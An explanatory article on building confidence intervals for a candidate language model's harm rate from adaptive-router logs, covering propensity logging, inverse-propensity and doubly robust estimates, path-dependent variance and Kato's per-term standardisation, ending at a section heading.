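# Confidence intervals for a new model's harm rate from the logs of an adaptive router

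## What is being estimated, and what must the router's log contain?

An AI developer releasing a new version of a language model, the *candidate*, runs it beside the versions already in service, and software called a router sends each request to one of them. An *adaptive router* changes its rule for choosing among them as results arrive, so that a version with good results gets more traffic. The developer wants to use the router's logs to estimate the candidate's *harm rate*, the share of all requests that would get an unsafe output if the candidate answered every one. This is a problem of off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one decision rule would perform from records that another rule produced.

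An estimate of that share needs a confidence interval, and the standard methods assume independent records. An adaptive router breaks this assumption because earlier results influence which requests the candidate answers later. *Confidence Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation from Dependent Samples via Bandit Algorithm* (Kato, 2020) proposes dividing each record's error by its own standard deviation before adding the errors up, and estimating those standard deviations from separate data or a held-back part of the log. The proof uses martingales, which are running totals whose next step averages zero whatever has happened so far. How far a developer can trust such intervals for events as rare as unsafe outputs depends first on how the harm rate is defined and what the log contains.

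### Routers that learn from live traffic

TensorZero's *Bandits in your LLM Gateway* describes one such router in detail. The company's open-source gateway, a layer of software between an application and the language models it calls, split traffic among competing variants, each a combination of model, prompt and settings. By default, the gateway rotated requests among the variants until each had ten samples. It then chose a variant at random for each request, and a background job updated the probabilities every few minutes using the feedback received so far. Once a statistical test identified a winner, the gateway sent it all later traffic. In a trial on extracting names from text, with two Claude models and two prompts, the two leading variants each had a little under 40% of the traffic about halfway through 2,000 requests. The gateway began sending all traffic to one of them somewhere between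 the 959th and 1,255th requests. TensorZero has since archived the code.

That gateway's operator chose the metric and could ask the software to raise or lower it. The metric could be yes-or-no, so an operator could have reported which outputs were unsafe and asked for fewer of them.

ChatGPT has used a learning router at far larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) described the router, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, as "continuously trained on real signals", including users' switches between models, preference rates and measured correctness. That December, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and Go plan subscribers, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. *Auto Router v2* (Dholakia, 2026) announced a router for the LiteLLM gateway that can use Thompson sampling to choose within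 pools of models. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the current evidence.

These systems mostly learn from satisfaction, correctness, speed or cost, so a developer who wants a harm rate usually has to add safety judgements to the log.

### The harm rate as the value of a policy

Write X for a request and Y for the *harm label*, which is 1 if a reviewer or an automatic classifier judges the output unsafe and 0 if not. Every request has a label that it would get if the candidate answered it, whether or not the candidate did. Call that label Y(c). The harm rate is its mean over the stream of requests:

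θ = E[Y(c)]

Y(c) is unobserved for most requests. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deployed router gets feedback only from the model it calls. If an older version answered a request, the log holds that version's output and label, but not the candidate's label for the same request.

Kato's framework handles this as the evaluation of a policy. A policy πᵉ gives the probability of choosing each version a for a request X, and its value is the expected outcome under those choices, E[Σₐ πᵉ(a | X) Y(a)]. The policy "always serve the candidate" puts probability 1 on the candidate and 0 on every other version. All terms of the sum then vanish except Y(c), and the value of the policy is θ. Kato's method covers only deterministic policies, those that leave nothing to chance. That costs a developer little here, since the decision at hand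 is whether to move all traffic to the new version. (Kato writes of rewards, which one wants to be high. The algebra is the same for a harm.)

### One record, in time order

A usable log entry is built in five steps. They follow the order in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Saco, 2026), with the model's output added as a separate step.

1. The request X arrives, with any other information that the router uses, such as the language or the type of account.
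2. The router computes the *propensity* π, the probability with which it will send this request to the candidate, and the log stores it.
3. The router draws a version at random with that probability.
4. The chosen version produces its output.
5. A reviewer or classifier attaches the harm label Y.

The label may affect how the router treats later requests only after step 5. It can arrive much later than the answer. TensorZero's engineers had to allow for feedback delays of minutes, hours or days. The entry therefore needs separate time stamps for the request and the label. Without both, an analyst cannot reconstruct what information the router had at a given moment.

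The log must store the propensity that the random draw actually used. If the routing rule proposes a probability of 0.005 of sending a request to the candidate and a safeguard raises it to a floor of 0.02, the log must record 0.02. Using 0.005 would give the candidate's label on that request four times its proper weight. Retries cause a subtler version of the same error. According to TensorZero's *Run adaptive A/B tests*, the gateway drew again among the variants when the first one failed, so a request first assigned to one variant could be answered by another. The probability at the first draw is then no longer the probability that the candidate answers.

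As a coarse check for gross mistakes, Saco recommends grouping requests by their logged propensity and comparing it with each group's share that went to the candidate. Among 50,000 requests logged at 10%, the candidate should have answered about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 67. A count of 5,600 would point to a bug, but Saco states that the check cannot certify correct logging. Even with a count of 5,020, errors could be canceling out within the group.

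An analyst also needs some information that individual request records don't contain. Kato's method requires the routing rule as a function, not just the propensity it gave for the logged request, because the calculation uses the propensities that other requests would have had at that moment. A developer should therefore save a copy of the rule at every update. Saco's list of things to keep also includes the floor or ceiling on propensities, the exact data and random seeds behind every fitted model used in the estimate, and the sample size at which the developer planned to compute the interval. Logs without propensities, or from a router that doesn't randomise its choices, need different methods.

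### A rollout of 100,000 requests

A small invented rollout will serve as the running example. A developer plans to observe 100,000 requests, and the candidate's true harm rate, which the developer does not know, is 0.2%. The router gives the candidate 10% of the first 50,000 requests. It should therefore answer about 5,000 of them and produce about 10 harmful outputs. The router then reacts once:

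- if the first half brought 11 or more harmful outputs from the candidate, its share falls to 2%, or about 1,000 of the remaining 50,000 requests;
- if the first half brought 10 or fewer, its share rises to 50%, or about 25,000 requests.

When 10 harmful outputs are expected, 11 or more occur by chance about 42% of the time. The same candidate can therefore finish the rollout having answered about 6,000 requests or about 30,000, depending on how many harmful outputs it happens to produce in the first half.

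An adaptive router makes later records in the log depend on earlier ones, because it uses past labels to change the propensity, the probability that the candidate answers a request. For request 70,000, the propensity is 2% or 50%, depending on the labels from the first 50,000 requests. The requests can still be independent of one another, and the candidate's chance of a harmful answer to a given request need not change. Kato's set-up holds both of these fixed over time.

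Dividing the candidate's harmful outputs by the number of requests it answered gives a biased estimate of its harm rate here. The candidate answers only about 1,000 more requests after an unlucky first half but 25,000 more after a lucky one, so later answers dilute a bad start much less than a good one. Over many repetitions of the rollout, the estimate averages about 0.217%, although the true rate is 0.2%. The bias is modest in this example, but averaging over more such rollouts would not remove it.

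### Two ways to weight the log

The *inverse-propensity estimate* removes the bias by letting each labelled answer stand for all the requests like it that went elsewhere. A request that had a 10% chance of reaching the candidate counts ten times if it did reach it, and zero times if it did not. Averaged over all n requests in the log, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ 1[candidate served] · Y / π

where 1[candidate served] equals 1 if the candidate answered and 0 otherwise. In the rollout, a harmful output from the first half adds 10 to the sum. One from the second half adds 50 if the share fell to 2%, and 2 if it rose to 50%. Suppose the first half brings 12 harmful outputs and the second half, at 2%, brings 2 more. The estimate is (12 × 10 + 2 × 50)/100,000, or 0.22%. A single further harmful output in that second half would lift it to 0.27%. With the share at 50%, one more would move the estimate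 by only 0.002 percentage points.

These weights exist only if every kind of request had some chance of reaching the candidate. Kato assumes a fixed upper limit on 1/π, which is equivalent to a positive lower limit on the propensity π. This condition is usually called *overlap*. The largest weight in the example is 50. A candidate that served none of the logged traffic has a propensity of zero throughout, so the formula gives no estimate.

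The *doubly robust estimate* adds a *harm predictor* f, a fitted model that takes a request and returns the probability that the candidate's answer to it is unsafe. The contribution of one request, its *score*, is

1[candidate served] · (Y − f(X)) / π + f(X)

Each request's score is its prediction, plus a weighted correction for the prediction's error if the candidate answered the request. The estimate of θ is the average score over all requests. If f is zero everywhere, this estimate equals the inverse-propensity estimate.

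Four requests are enough to show both. The harm probabilities below are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic short. The router starts at a propensity of 0.4, then halves it after a harmful output.

| Request | π | Answered by | Y | f(X) | Inverse-propensity term | Doubly robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | candidate | 1 | 0.6 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | (1 − 0.6)/0.4 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
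| 2 | 0.2 | older version | not used | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | candidate | 0 | 0.1 | 0/0.2 = 0 | (0 − 0.1)/0.2 + 0.1 = −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | older version | not used | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | | | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Single scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, but this is harmless because only their average has to be correct. For example, if the candidate's answer to request 1 would be unsafe, the correct label is 1. Before the draw, there is a 0.4 probability that the candidate will answer and the score will be 1.6, and a 0.6 probability that it will not answer and the score will be 0.6. The mean score is 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, which matches the label. If the answer would be safe, the two possible scores are −0.9 and 0.6, and their mean under the same probabilities is 0.

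Saco proves the general result for the difference between two treatments, and the argument for a single version is short. Let p(X) be the true probability that the candidate's answer to request X is unsafe. Given X, π and everything that came before, the weighted correction has mean π · (p(X) − f(X))/π = p(X) − f(X). Adding f(X) gives p(X), whose mean over incoming requests is θ. Because f cancels, the estimate centres on the harm rate even if the predictor is badly wrong, provided that (1) the logged π is the true one, (2) the draw uses no hidden information about how the answer would turn out, (3) new requests keep coming from the same stream, and (4) neither the request's own label nor any later one was used to fit f.

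This argument still holds when the router adapts, because each step conditions on the past. Whatever share the candidate has at request 70,000, the error of that request's score (the score minus θ) has mean zero given the history. A sequence of errors with this property is a *martingale difference sequence*. The average score is therefore unbiased in the running example, even though the raw share is not. The spread of the average score, however, depends on the path the router took.

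What a good predictor buys is precision. Saco's formula for the variance of a score, cut down to one version, reads

p(1 − p)/π + ((1 − π)/π) · (f − p)²

for a request with harm probability p. Only the second term depends on f, and it vanishes when the prediction is exact. For rare harms the gain can be tiny. If every request carries the same 0.2% risk and π is 10%, the first term is about 0.02, and a perfect predictor removes less than a fiftieth of one per cent of a single unit, or 0.2% of the variance. If the whole risk sits in one request out of a hundred, each with a 20% chance of an unsafe answer, a perfect predictor removes about 18%. So the predictor earns its place only where it can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

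### What a 95% interval promises

A 95% confidence interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its *coverage* is how often it would contain the true value if the whole process were repeated. In each repetition for an adaptive log, new requests arrive, the router makes new draws, and it reacts to the labels those draws produce. 95% coverage means that if the developer could run the rollout 1,000 times, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true value, 0.2%. It does not mean that the one interval the developer has contains the true value with 95% probability.

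Even if the candidate answered all 100,000 requests, the standard error would be 0.014 percentage points, because θ is defined over the whole stream and the log holds only a sample from it. Routing part of the traffic elsewhere widens the interval further.

The coverage guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Kato and Saco both prove it only in the limit, so coverage approaches 95% as the log grows and can fall short in a log with few harmful outputs. The guarantee counts misses on either side equally, although a developer deciding on a release should worry most about an interval wholly below the true rate. It is also an average over the paths the router might have taken. In the running example, intervals that covered the truth 90% of the time after a cut to 2% and 98.6% of the time after a rise to 50% could still average 95%. A developer who saw an alarming first half would then have the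 less reliable interval. Saco warns of this pattern, in which overall coverage looks right while the interval is too narrow on some paths and too wide on others.

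## Why do ordinary error bars fail on adaptive logs?

To put an ordinary error bar on a rate, a developer divides the number of unsafe outputs among the candidate's answers by the total number of answers, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. This works if the estimate is centred on the true rate and its errors follow a bell curve of known width. Under an adaptive router, the raw rate is biased. Weighting by the propensities removes the bias, but the width of the error distribution can then depend on the sequence of choices the router happened to make.

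### The raw rate in the running example

Harmful outputs in the invented rollout are rare and independent, so the number of them in the first half approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10. The table groups the possible rollouts by how the router reacts and sets the number of answers to its expected value.

| First half | Chance | Mean harmful outputs, first half | Mean harmful outputs, second half | Answers | Mean raw rate |
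|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more harmful, share cut to 2% | 41.7% | 13.00 | 2 | 6,000 | 15.00/6,000 = 0.250% |
| 10 or fewer harmful, share raised to 50% | 58.3% | 7.85 | 50 | 30,000 | 57.85/30,000 = 0.193% |

Weighting the two rates by their probabilities gives an average of 0.417 × 0.250% + 0.583 × 0.193% = 0.217%, against a true rate of 0.200%. At the halfway point, the raw rate averages 0.260% in the runs that are about to be cut and 0.157% in the others. Later answers raise the low figure most of the way back to 0.2% but barely lower the high one.

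The 0.193% matters more for a release decision than the 0.217%. A developer considering moving all traffic to the candidate has usually just watched its share go up, and on those runs the raw rate understates the harm. Understating the harm can put a more harmful model in front of every user, which is worse than the delay and extra testing that overstating it causes. The understatement here is small, at 0.007 percentage points compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.026 for 30,000 answers. It is much larger for a developer who reads the raw rate at the moment of the switch, when it averages 0.157%.

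*On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) shows when the bias changes direction like this. (A multi-armed bandit is a problem of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, and an adaptive router is one way of solving it.) Let N be the number of answers from the candidate. Take some event, such as "the share rose", and define a quantity that equals 1/N if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If changing any one of the candidate's outputs from unsafe to safe can never decrease this quantity, then the raw harm rate, averaged over the runs where the event happens, is at or below the true rate. The running example meets this condition because N is fixed at 30,000 after a rise, so a safer output can change the quantity from 0 to 1/30,000 but never the reverse.

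Shin and colleagues also give an example in which a company tests several prototypes and stops a test early if the average revenue crosses an upper boundary. Over all runs the averages are biased upward, but the averages for rejected prototypes are biased downward. An analyst who knows only the overall bias might wrongly conclude that the rejected prototypes are even worse than they look. It would be the same mistake to treat 0.193% as a cautious figure because raw harm rates are generally biased upward.

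### Which way does a router push the raw rate?

The overall bias in the example follows from a theorem in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017). The theorem concerns rules that choose among options to earn rewards. Under two conditions, the average observed reward of every option is, in expectation, at or below its true mean. The first condition, called Exploit, is that if a rule would choose an option with a poor record, it would also choose that option with a better record of the same length, other things being equal. The second is that when the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect how it chooses among the others. With only two options, Exploit is enough. The theorem covers common bandit rules, including Thompson sampling.

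If a safe output counts as a reward of 1 and a harmful one as 0, an average reward that is biased low gives a raw harm rate that is biased high. This holds for every version in the rollout, including the best one. The bias is zero only if the number of times the rule chooses a version does not depend on that version's results.

A rollout of three requests is enough to check it by hand. Nie and colleagues give an exact formula for a rule that tries two options once each and then gives the third turn to the one with the better result, with ties going to option 1. Let the candidate be option 1, and let both versions produce unsafe outputs half the time:

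- With probability 1/2 the candidate's first answer is safe. It answers again, and its raw harm rate averages 1/4.
- With probability 1/4 both first answers are unsafe. The candidate wins the tie, answers again, and averages 3/4.
- With probability 1/4 only the candidate's first answer is unsafe. It gets no second turn, and its raw rate stays at 1.

The mean is 1/8 + 3/16 + 1/4 = 0.5625, which is 6.25 percentage points too high and matches their formula. All of the excess comes from the last case, in which the candidate starts badly and never gives a second answer, which on average would have lowered its estimated harm rate.

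How long the bias lasts depends on the rule. Nie and colleagues simulated two options with mean rewards of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1, and recorded biases between −0.25 and −0.29 after eight draws. A rule that kept making 10% of its choices at random had almost no bias in long runs. A purely greedy rule still had a bias of −0.2 after 1,000 draws, because it could stop choosing an option permanently after a few bad results.

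The direction of the bias also depends on what the router rewards. A router that learns from user satisfaction may send more traffic to a version whose answers please users but would fail a safety review. Suppose the router in the running example instead raised the share to 50% after 11 or more harmful outputs and cut it to 2% after 10 or fewer. The raw rate would then average 0.183%, below the true rate. A developer therefore can't assume that the raw rate overstates the harm rate.

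### Why the doubly robust score stays centred

The doubly robust score avoids this bias, because its errors form a martingale difference sequence. To put that in symbols, write Hₜ₋₁ for the history, meaning everything on record before request t arrives, and Γₜ for the score of request t. By the argument in the previous section, the error zₜ = Γₜ − θ satisfies

E[zₜ | Hₜ₋₁] = 0

provided that the harm predictor fₜ is *predictable*, that is, computed only from Hₜ₋₁. As Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out, the predictor may even settle on the wrong answer as data accumulate.

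The average score avoids the raw rate's bias because it divides by the total number of requests, n, which the developer fixed in advance. The raw rate divides by the number of answers the candidate gave, which is random and correlated with the labels in the numerator. Hadad and colleagues identify this difference in denominators as the key to their proof.

An estimate that is unbiased given the past can still be biased given what happens later. In the running example, the inverse-propensity estimate (the special case with fₜ = 0) averages (7.85 × 10 + 50 × 2)/100,000 = 0.179% on runs where the share rises and 0.230% on runs where it falls. Its mean over all runs is exactly 0.2%, the true rate. But on the runs where the share rises, which are the most likely to end in a release, it is further from the truth than the raw rate, which averages 0.193%. The inverse-propensity estimate always gives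 the first half of the requests half of the total weight, so a lucky first half counts for more than it does in the raw rate.

### When do the errors add up to a bell curve?

For independent records, the central limit theorem is what justifies the 1.96. It states that a sum of many small independent errors is approximately normal, meaning that it follows a bell curve. A version for martingale differences replaces independence with weaker conditions. Write σₜ² = E[zₜ² | Hₜ₋₁] for the conditional variance of request t's score, and sₙ² for the expected total, E[σ₁² + … + σₙ²]. The theorem has two conditions:

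1. Σ σₜ² / sₙ² → 1 in probability. In a long log, the summed conditional variance of the actual run is close to its average over all possible runs.
2. For every ε > 0, (1/sₙ²) Σ E[zₜ² · 1(|zₜ| > ε·sₙ)] → 0. No handful of very large errors supplies a lasting share of the total variance.

If both conditions hold, Σ zₜ / sₙ approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the coverage of the interval "estimate ± 1.96 · sₙ/n" approaches 95% as n grows. Kato states the conditions in this form and also gives a textbook version with slightly different conditions.

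The errors are uncorrelated even when they are dependent. For an earlier request s and a later request t, the mean of zₛ · zₜ is the mean of zₛ · E[zₜ | Hₜ₋₁], which is zero. The variance of the sum is therefore exactly sₙ², whatever the router does, but an adaptive router can still keep the sum's distribution from being approximately normal.

Overlap ensures condition 2 in the limit. If no propensity falls below 2%, no score can be much above 50, while sₙ keeps growing with the log. But in the running example sₙ is only about 57 at 100,000 requests, so one harmful output after a cut still moves the sum by nearly a full standard deviation. Rare harms therefore require far more data than the theorem's limit suggests. The router can, however, break condition 1.

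### The variance depends on the router's path

The conditional variance is easy to work out for the inverse-propensity estimate. The term for one request is 1/π with probability π·θ and zero otherwise. Its mean square is θ/π and its mean is θ, so

σ² = θ/π − θ²

With θ = 0.002 the second part is only 0.000004, and the variance is close to 0.002/π.

| Period | Candidate's share | Variance per request | Sum over 50,000 requests |
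|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 10% | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| Second half after a cut | 2% | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| Second half after a rise | 50% | 0.004 | 200 |

The summed conditional variance is 6,000 in a run with a cut and 1,200 in a run with a rise. Dividing the square roots by 100,000 gives standard errors of 0.077 and 0.035 percentage points. The average of the summed variance over all runs, sₙ², is about 3,200. The ratio in condition 1 is therefore never near 1, because it is 1.87 in the 42% of runs with a cut and 0.37 in the rest.

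A longer log does not help. Suppose the developer observes 10 million requests, and the router cuts the new model's share if the first half brings more than 1,000 harmful outputs, again the expected number, and raises it otherwise. The two reactions are now about equally likely, and the variance is about 1.67 times its average after a cut and 0.33 times its average after a rise. If the developer uses one standard error based on the average variance, and the counts are roughly normally distributed, nominal 95% intervals cover the truth about 87% of the time after a cut and 99.9% of the time after a rise, or 93.5% overall.

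Computing the variance from the path the router followed would give each interval the right width, but the estimate would still be biased low after a rise. In this larger rollout, about 5% of the intervals after a rise would fall entirely below the true rate, instead of the 2.5% a developer would expect. Two-sided coverage would remain at 95%, but only because this router happens to switch at the exact middle of a symmetric curve.

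The failure depends on the true rate being close to the router's threshold. If the router cut the share only above 1,500 harmful outputs, a candidate with a 0.2% harm rate would almost never reach that number. Every run would then take the same path, and condition 1 would hold.

A good harm predictor doesn't remove the problem either, because the variance from the label itself is still multiplied by 1/π. In the earlier case, one request in a hundred has a 20% chance of an unsafe answer and the rest have none. With a perfect predictor, the variance per request is 0.0804 at a 2% share and 0.0036 at 50%. The predictor lowers the ratio between them from 25 to about 22.

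Hadad and colleagues simulated a design much like this one. Two options had identical, normally distributed outcomes. Each got half of the first 500,000 draws, and then the one with the better average got 90% of the next 500,000. Over a million repetitions, the plain average for one option was biased downward. The inverse-propensity estimate was centred correctly, but its distribution mixed a narrow curve, from runs where the option got the 90% share, with a wide one, from runs where it got 10%. The variance per draw is 1 divided by the option's share, so it averages about 1.6 in the first group of runs and 6 in the second. Because the options are identical, each wins half the time however long the first stage lasts, so a longer first stage doesn't remove the mixture. Hadad and colleagues note that setting a minimum propensity does not solve this, so overlap alone is not enough.

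### Do common routing rules break the condition?

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, showed that standard rules can fail in the same way. In their set-up the rule changes only between batches, which suits gateways that update their probabilities every few minutes. In the simplest case, the first batch splits evenly between two options, and Thompson sampling sets the split for the second. If one option is better, a large first batch reveals it, and the probability of choosing that option goes to its upper limit in every run. If the two are equal, the probability varies across runs instead of settling at one half. Before any floor or ceiling is applied, its distribution approaches uniform between 0% and 100%.

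Ordinary error bars fail on logs from Thompson sampling because the rule turns the first batch's z-score (the observed difference divided by its standard error) into a probability. When the options are equal, the z-score has the same bell-curve distribution for a batch of a hundred as for a batch of a million. A larger batch shrinks the chance difference between the options, but it shrinks the standard error by the same factor, so chance moves the probability just as much. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under Thompson sampling and two other widely used rules, the ordinary difference between the two averages does not approach a normal distribution when the options are equal, however large the batches get.

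Their simulations show the effect on error bars:

- With 25 batches of 100 draws and two equal options, the z-scores of the ordinary estimate visibly departed from a bell curve.
- With 25 batches, propensities held between 5% and 95%, and a real but small difference between the options, nominal 95% intervals covered the truth less than 95% of the time.
- With batches of 25, propensities between 10% and 90%, and 100,000 repetitions, the ordinary test at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis of no difference too often.

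The second of these results matters most in practice, since two model versions are never exactly equal. The difference between them has to be large compared with the noise, and with rare harms it usually isn't. Suppose a candidate has a harm rate of 0.2% and an older version has 0.1%. After 5,000 answers from each, the true difference is only 1.3 standard errors, even though the candidate is twice as harmful. The candidate would look safer by chance about one time in ten, so a router that compares harm counts would still divide traffic quite differently from run to run.

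Those simulations used normally distributed outcomes and compared two options. The same researchers, Zhang, Janson and Murphy, later tested yes-or-no outcomes, which are closer to harm labels, in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*. They used Thompson sampling, with a 5% floor on the propensities, to choose between two equally good options, then fitted a standard model for binary outcomes to the data. Over 5,000 repetitions, nominal 90% confidence regions from the unweighted fit covered the truth well under 90% of the time, and coverage did not improve as the log grew. But yes and no were about equally common in their data, so we can't assume the shortfall would be the same size at a harm rate of 0.2%.

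A router that is very good at choosing among options can make ordinary error bars especially unreliable. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) studies rules that achieve the best possible worst-case loss from choosing inferior options. It calls a rule stable if the number of times the rule picks each option, divided by some number fixed in advance, approaches 1. For the raw average, this is equivalent to condition 1, because the summed conditional variance is proportional to the number of picks. The paper proves that nine such rules are unstable when the options are identical. In simulations with 10,000 draws and 5,000 repetitions, ordinary intervals had coverage well below the nominal level for every rule tested. Some older rules are stable, so the raw rate can still be used in long logs from those rules.

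### Waiting for the router to settle

Earlier work on doubly robust scores avoided the problem by assuming that the propensities converge to a fixed rule. The conditional variance then also converges, condition 1 holds, and the plain average of the scores is normal in the limit. Kato objects that this assumption is hard to justify if the routing algorithm changes during the rollout. This happens when a developer replaces the router halfway through or tightens it after an incident.

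Hadad and colleagues object more generally that, although most adaptive rules would eventually settle, the time they need depends on the unknown gap between the options. People also tend to use such rules when data are expensive, so they seldom collect much after the rule has settled. The router in the running example does settle, since it changes the share only once, but it settles on 2% in some runs and 50% in others. The assumption requires the same limit in every run.

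Kato drops the assumption and divides each error by its own conditional standard deviation, so that every term has variance 1 whichever path the router takes.

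## How does standardising each term repair the interval?

Kato divides each error by its conditional standard deviation σₜ, which makes the total variance constant. A little algebra then turns the sum of these standardised errors into a confidence interval for the harm rate.

### From standardised errors to an interval

Write uₜ = zₜ/σₜ for the standardised error of request t, where zₜ = Γₜ − θ is the error of its score. The history before request t already determines σₜ, which depends on the router's current rule, the current harm predictor and the stream of requests, but not on request t itself. It can therefore come outside the conditional expectation:

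E[uₜ | Hₜ₋₁] = E[zₜ | Hₜ₋₁] / σₜ = 0

E[uₜ² | Hₜ₋₁] = σₜ² / σₜ² = 1

The standardised errors are still a martingale difference sequence (first line), and their conditional variances over n requests sum to exactly n in every run (second line). The first condition of the central limit theorem therefore holds without any assumption about where the router settles. The second condition, that a few huge errors don't dominate the sum, holds if overlap keeps the scores bounded and σₜ is bounded away from zero. Then Σuₜ/√n approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

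The unknown θ sits inside each uₜ, so the next step is to separate it out:

Σ uₜ = Σ (Γₜ/σₜ) − θ · Σ (1/σₜ)

The left side has mean zero. Setting it to zero and solving for θ gives the estimator, a weighted average of the scores with weights 1/σₜ:

θ̂ = Σ (Γₜ/σₜ) / Σ (1/σₜ)

Its error is Σuₜ / Σ(1/σₜ). The numerator has standard deviation √n, so the standard error is √n / Σ(1/σₜ), and the 95% interval is

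θ̂ ± 1.96 · √n / Σ (1/σₜ)

If every σₜ has the same value σ, the estimator becomes the plain average and the standard error becomes the familiar σ/√n. (In Kato's theorem for known σₜ, the printed scaling lacks a factor of 1/n. Taken literally, it would make the standard error in the running example 100,000 times too small. The theorem for estimated σₜ has the right scaling.)

Standardising each term predates its use on router logs. In *Statistical inference for the mean outcome under a possibly non-unique optimal treatment*, Luedtke and van der Laan (2016) set out to estimate the average outcome if every patient received the better of two treatments. For patients to whom the choice makes no difference, the estimated best treatment can keep changing as data arrive, and the variance of the scores may not settle. They divided each term by an estimate of its conditional standard deviation and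 obtained the same interval. Their observations were independent draws from one population, although Kato describes their problem as one of batch updates. In their follow-up, *Parametric-Rate Inference for One-Sided Differentiable Parameters* (2016), they noted that the martingale argument also covers data drawn in sequence, including data from bandits. Kato adds a way to estimate σₜ from a separate set of requests when the router's choice depends on the request.

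### The running example with the new weights

For inverse-propensity scores, σ² = θ/π − θ², which gives these weights at a harm rate of 0.2%:

| Candidate's share | σ | Weight 1/σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.141 | 7.07 |
| 2% | 0.316 | 3.16 |
| 50% | 0.063 | 15.82 |

If the router cuts the share, the weights add up to 50,000 × (7.07 + 3.16), or about 512,000. The square root of 100,000 is 316, so the standard error is 316/512,000, or 0.062 percentage points. If the router raises the share, the weights add up to about 1,145,000 and the standard error is 0.028 points. The plain average had standard errors of 0.077 and 0.035 points, so the new intervals are about a fifth narrower.

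With harms this rare, σ is almost exactly proportional to 1/√π, and the weight to √π. A harmful output has a score of 1/π, so after weighting it counts for 1/√π, which is 1.41 at a 50% share, 3.16 at 10% and 7.07 at 2%. The earlier run had 12 harmful outputs in the first half, at a 10% share, and 2 in the second, after the cut to 2%. The values of √π add up to 22,882, so the estimate is (12 × 3.16 + 2 × 7.07)/22,882, or 0.228%. With the true σ, the interval runs from 0.11% to 0.35%. One more harmful output after the cut would raise the estimate by 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the plain average. A single label can therefore still move the estimate by half a standard error, so the bell curve remains a rough approximation in a log of this size.

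The narrower interval is a side benefit. The repair is visible in the ratio of the estimate's error to the standard error of the path the router took. The 1.96 is right only if this ratio follows a standard bell curve. The table compares the ratio's mean for three ways of weighting the scores, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Weight on each score | Standard error after a cut | Standard error after a rise | Mean ratio after a cut | Mean ratio after a rise | Mean ratio over all runs |
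|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.077 | 0.035 | +0.39 | −0.62 | −0.20 |
| 1/σ | 0.062 | 0.028 | +0.67 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 1/σ² | 0.058 | 0.026 | +0.87 | −0.28 | +0.20 |

The ratio is negative after a rise because the router raises the share only when the first half went well. With equal weights, the first half contributes 83% of the variance after a rise and 17% after a cut. Lucky first halves therefore move the ratio more than unlucky ones, and the estimate is too low on average relative to its standard error. With weights of 1/σ, the two halves contribute equally to the variance after either a rise or a cut, so the effects of lucky and unlucky first halves cancel.

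In the larger rollout of 10 million requests, where the counts are close to normal, 2.9% of intervals would fall wholly below the true rate and 2.1% wholly above it if the terms were weighted equally and the standard error came from the actual path. Weighting each term by 1/σ brings both figures to the intended 2.5%. In this example, most of the improvement over a single average standard error comes from using the actual path's variance, and standardisation corrects the remaining imbalance.

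Standardising each term doesn't correct the imbalance within each path. After a rise in the larger rollout, about 4.9% of the standardised intervals would still lie wholly below the true rate, nearly as many as with equal weights, whereas almost none would after a cut.

The point estimate also has a small bias. In the 100,000-request example, the estimate averages about 0.210% over all runs, against a true rate of 0.200%. Hadad and colleagues trace this kind of bias to the random denominator, here Σ(1/σₜ), which is correlated with the errors in the numerator. The bias shrinks as the log grows, though in this example only about as fast as the standard error. The interval still keeps its coverage because the theorem concerns the ratio of the two.

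### Why not the weights with the smallest variance?

Kato also defends the weights 1/σ by claiming, mistakenly, that they minimise the variance of the estimate. If uncorrelated scores have variances σₜ² and fixed weights wₜ that add up to 1, the variance of their weighted average is Σwₜ²σₜ². At the minimum, moving a little weight from one score to another must leave this sum unchanged, so wₜσₜ² must be the same for every t. The best weights are therefore proportional to 1/σₜ², as Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021) also note in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*. In the running example, these weights would give standard errors of 0.058 and 0.026 points.

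Weighting by 1/σₜ² brings back the dependence on the path. Each weighted error zₜ/σₜ² has conditional variance 1/σₜ², so the summed conditional variance is 3 million after a cut and 15 million after a rise, compared with an average of about 10 million over all runs. The ratio of the sum to that average has to approach 1, but it is 0.3 in some runs and 1.5 in the others, and a longer log doesn't bring the two values together.

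Weighting each score by 1/σ², the choice that looks most efficient, undoes most of the correction that the propensities supplied. When harms are rare, 1/σ² is nearly proportional to π. Multiplying a harmful output's score of 1/π by π gives 1, so every harmful output counts once, and the estimate is the number of harmful outputs divided by the sum of the propensities. Hadad and colleagues observe that this differs from the raw average only in its denominator, which is the expected number of answers instead of the actual number. In the running example, the estimate has the same mean as the raw rate on either path, so it averages 0.217% overall.

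Weighting each term by 1/σ makes the interval about 7% wider here, but it prevents the router from influencing the total variance. Zhan and colleagues study both kinds of weights and prove a normal limit only for the 1/σ kind.

### Computing σ needs the router's old rules

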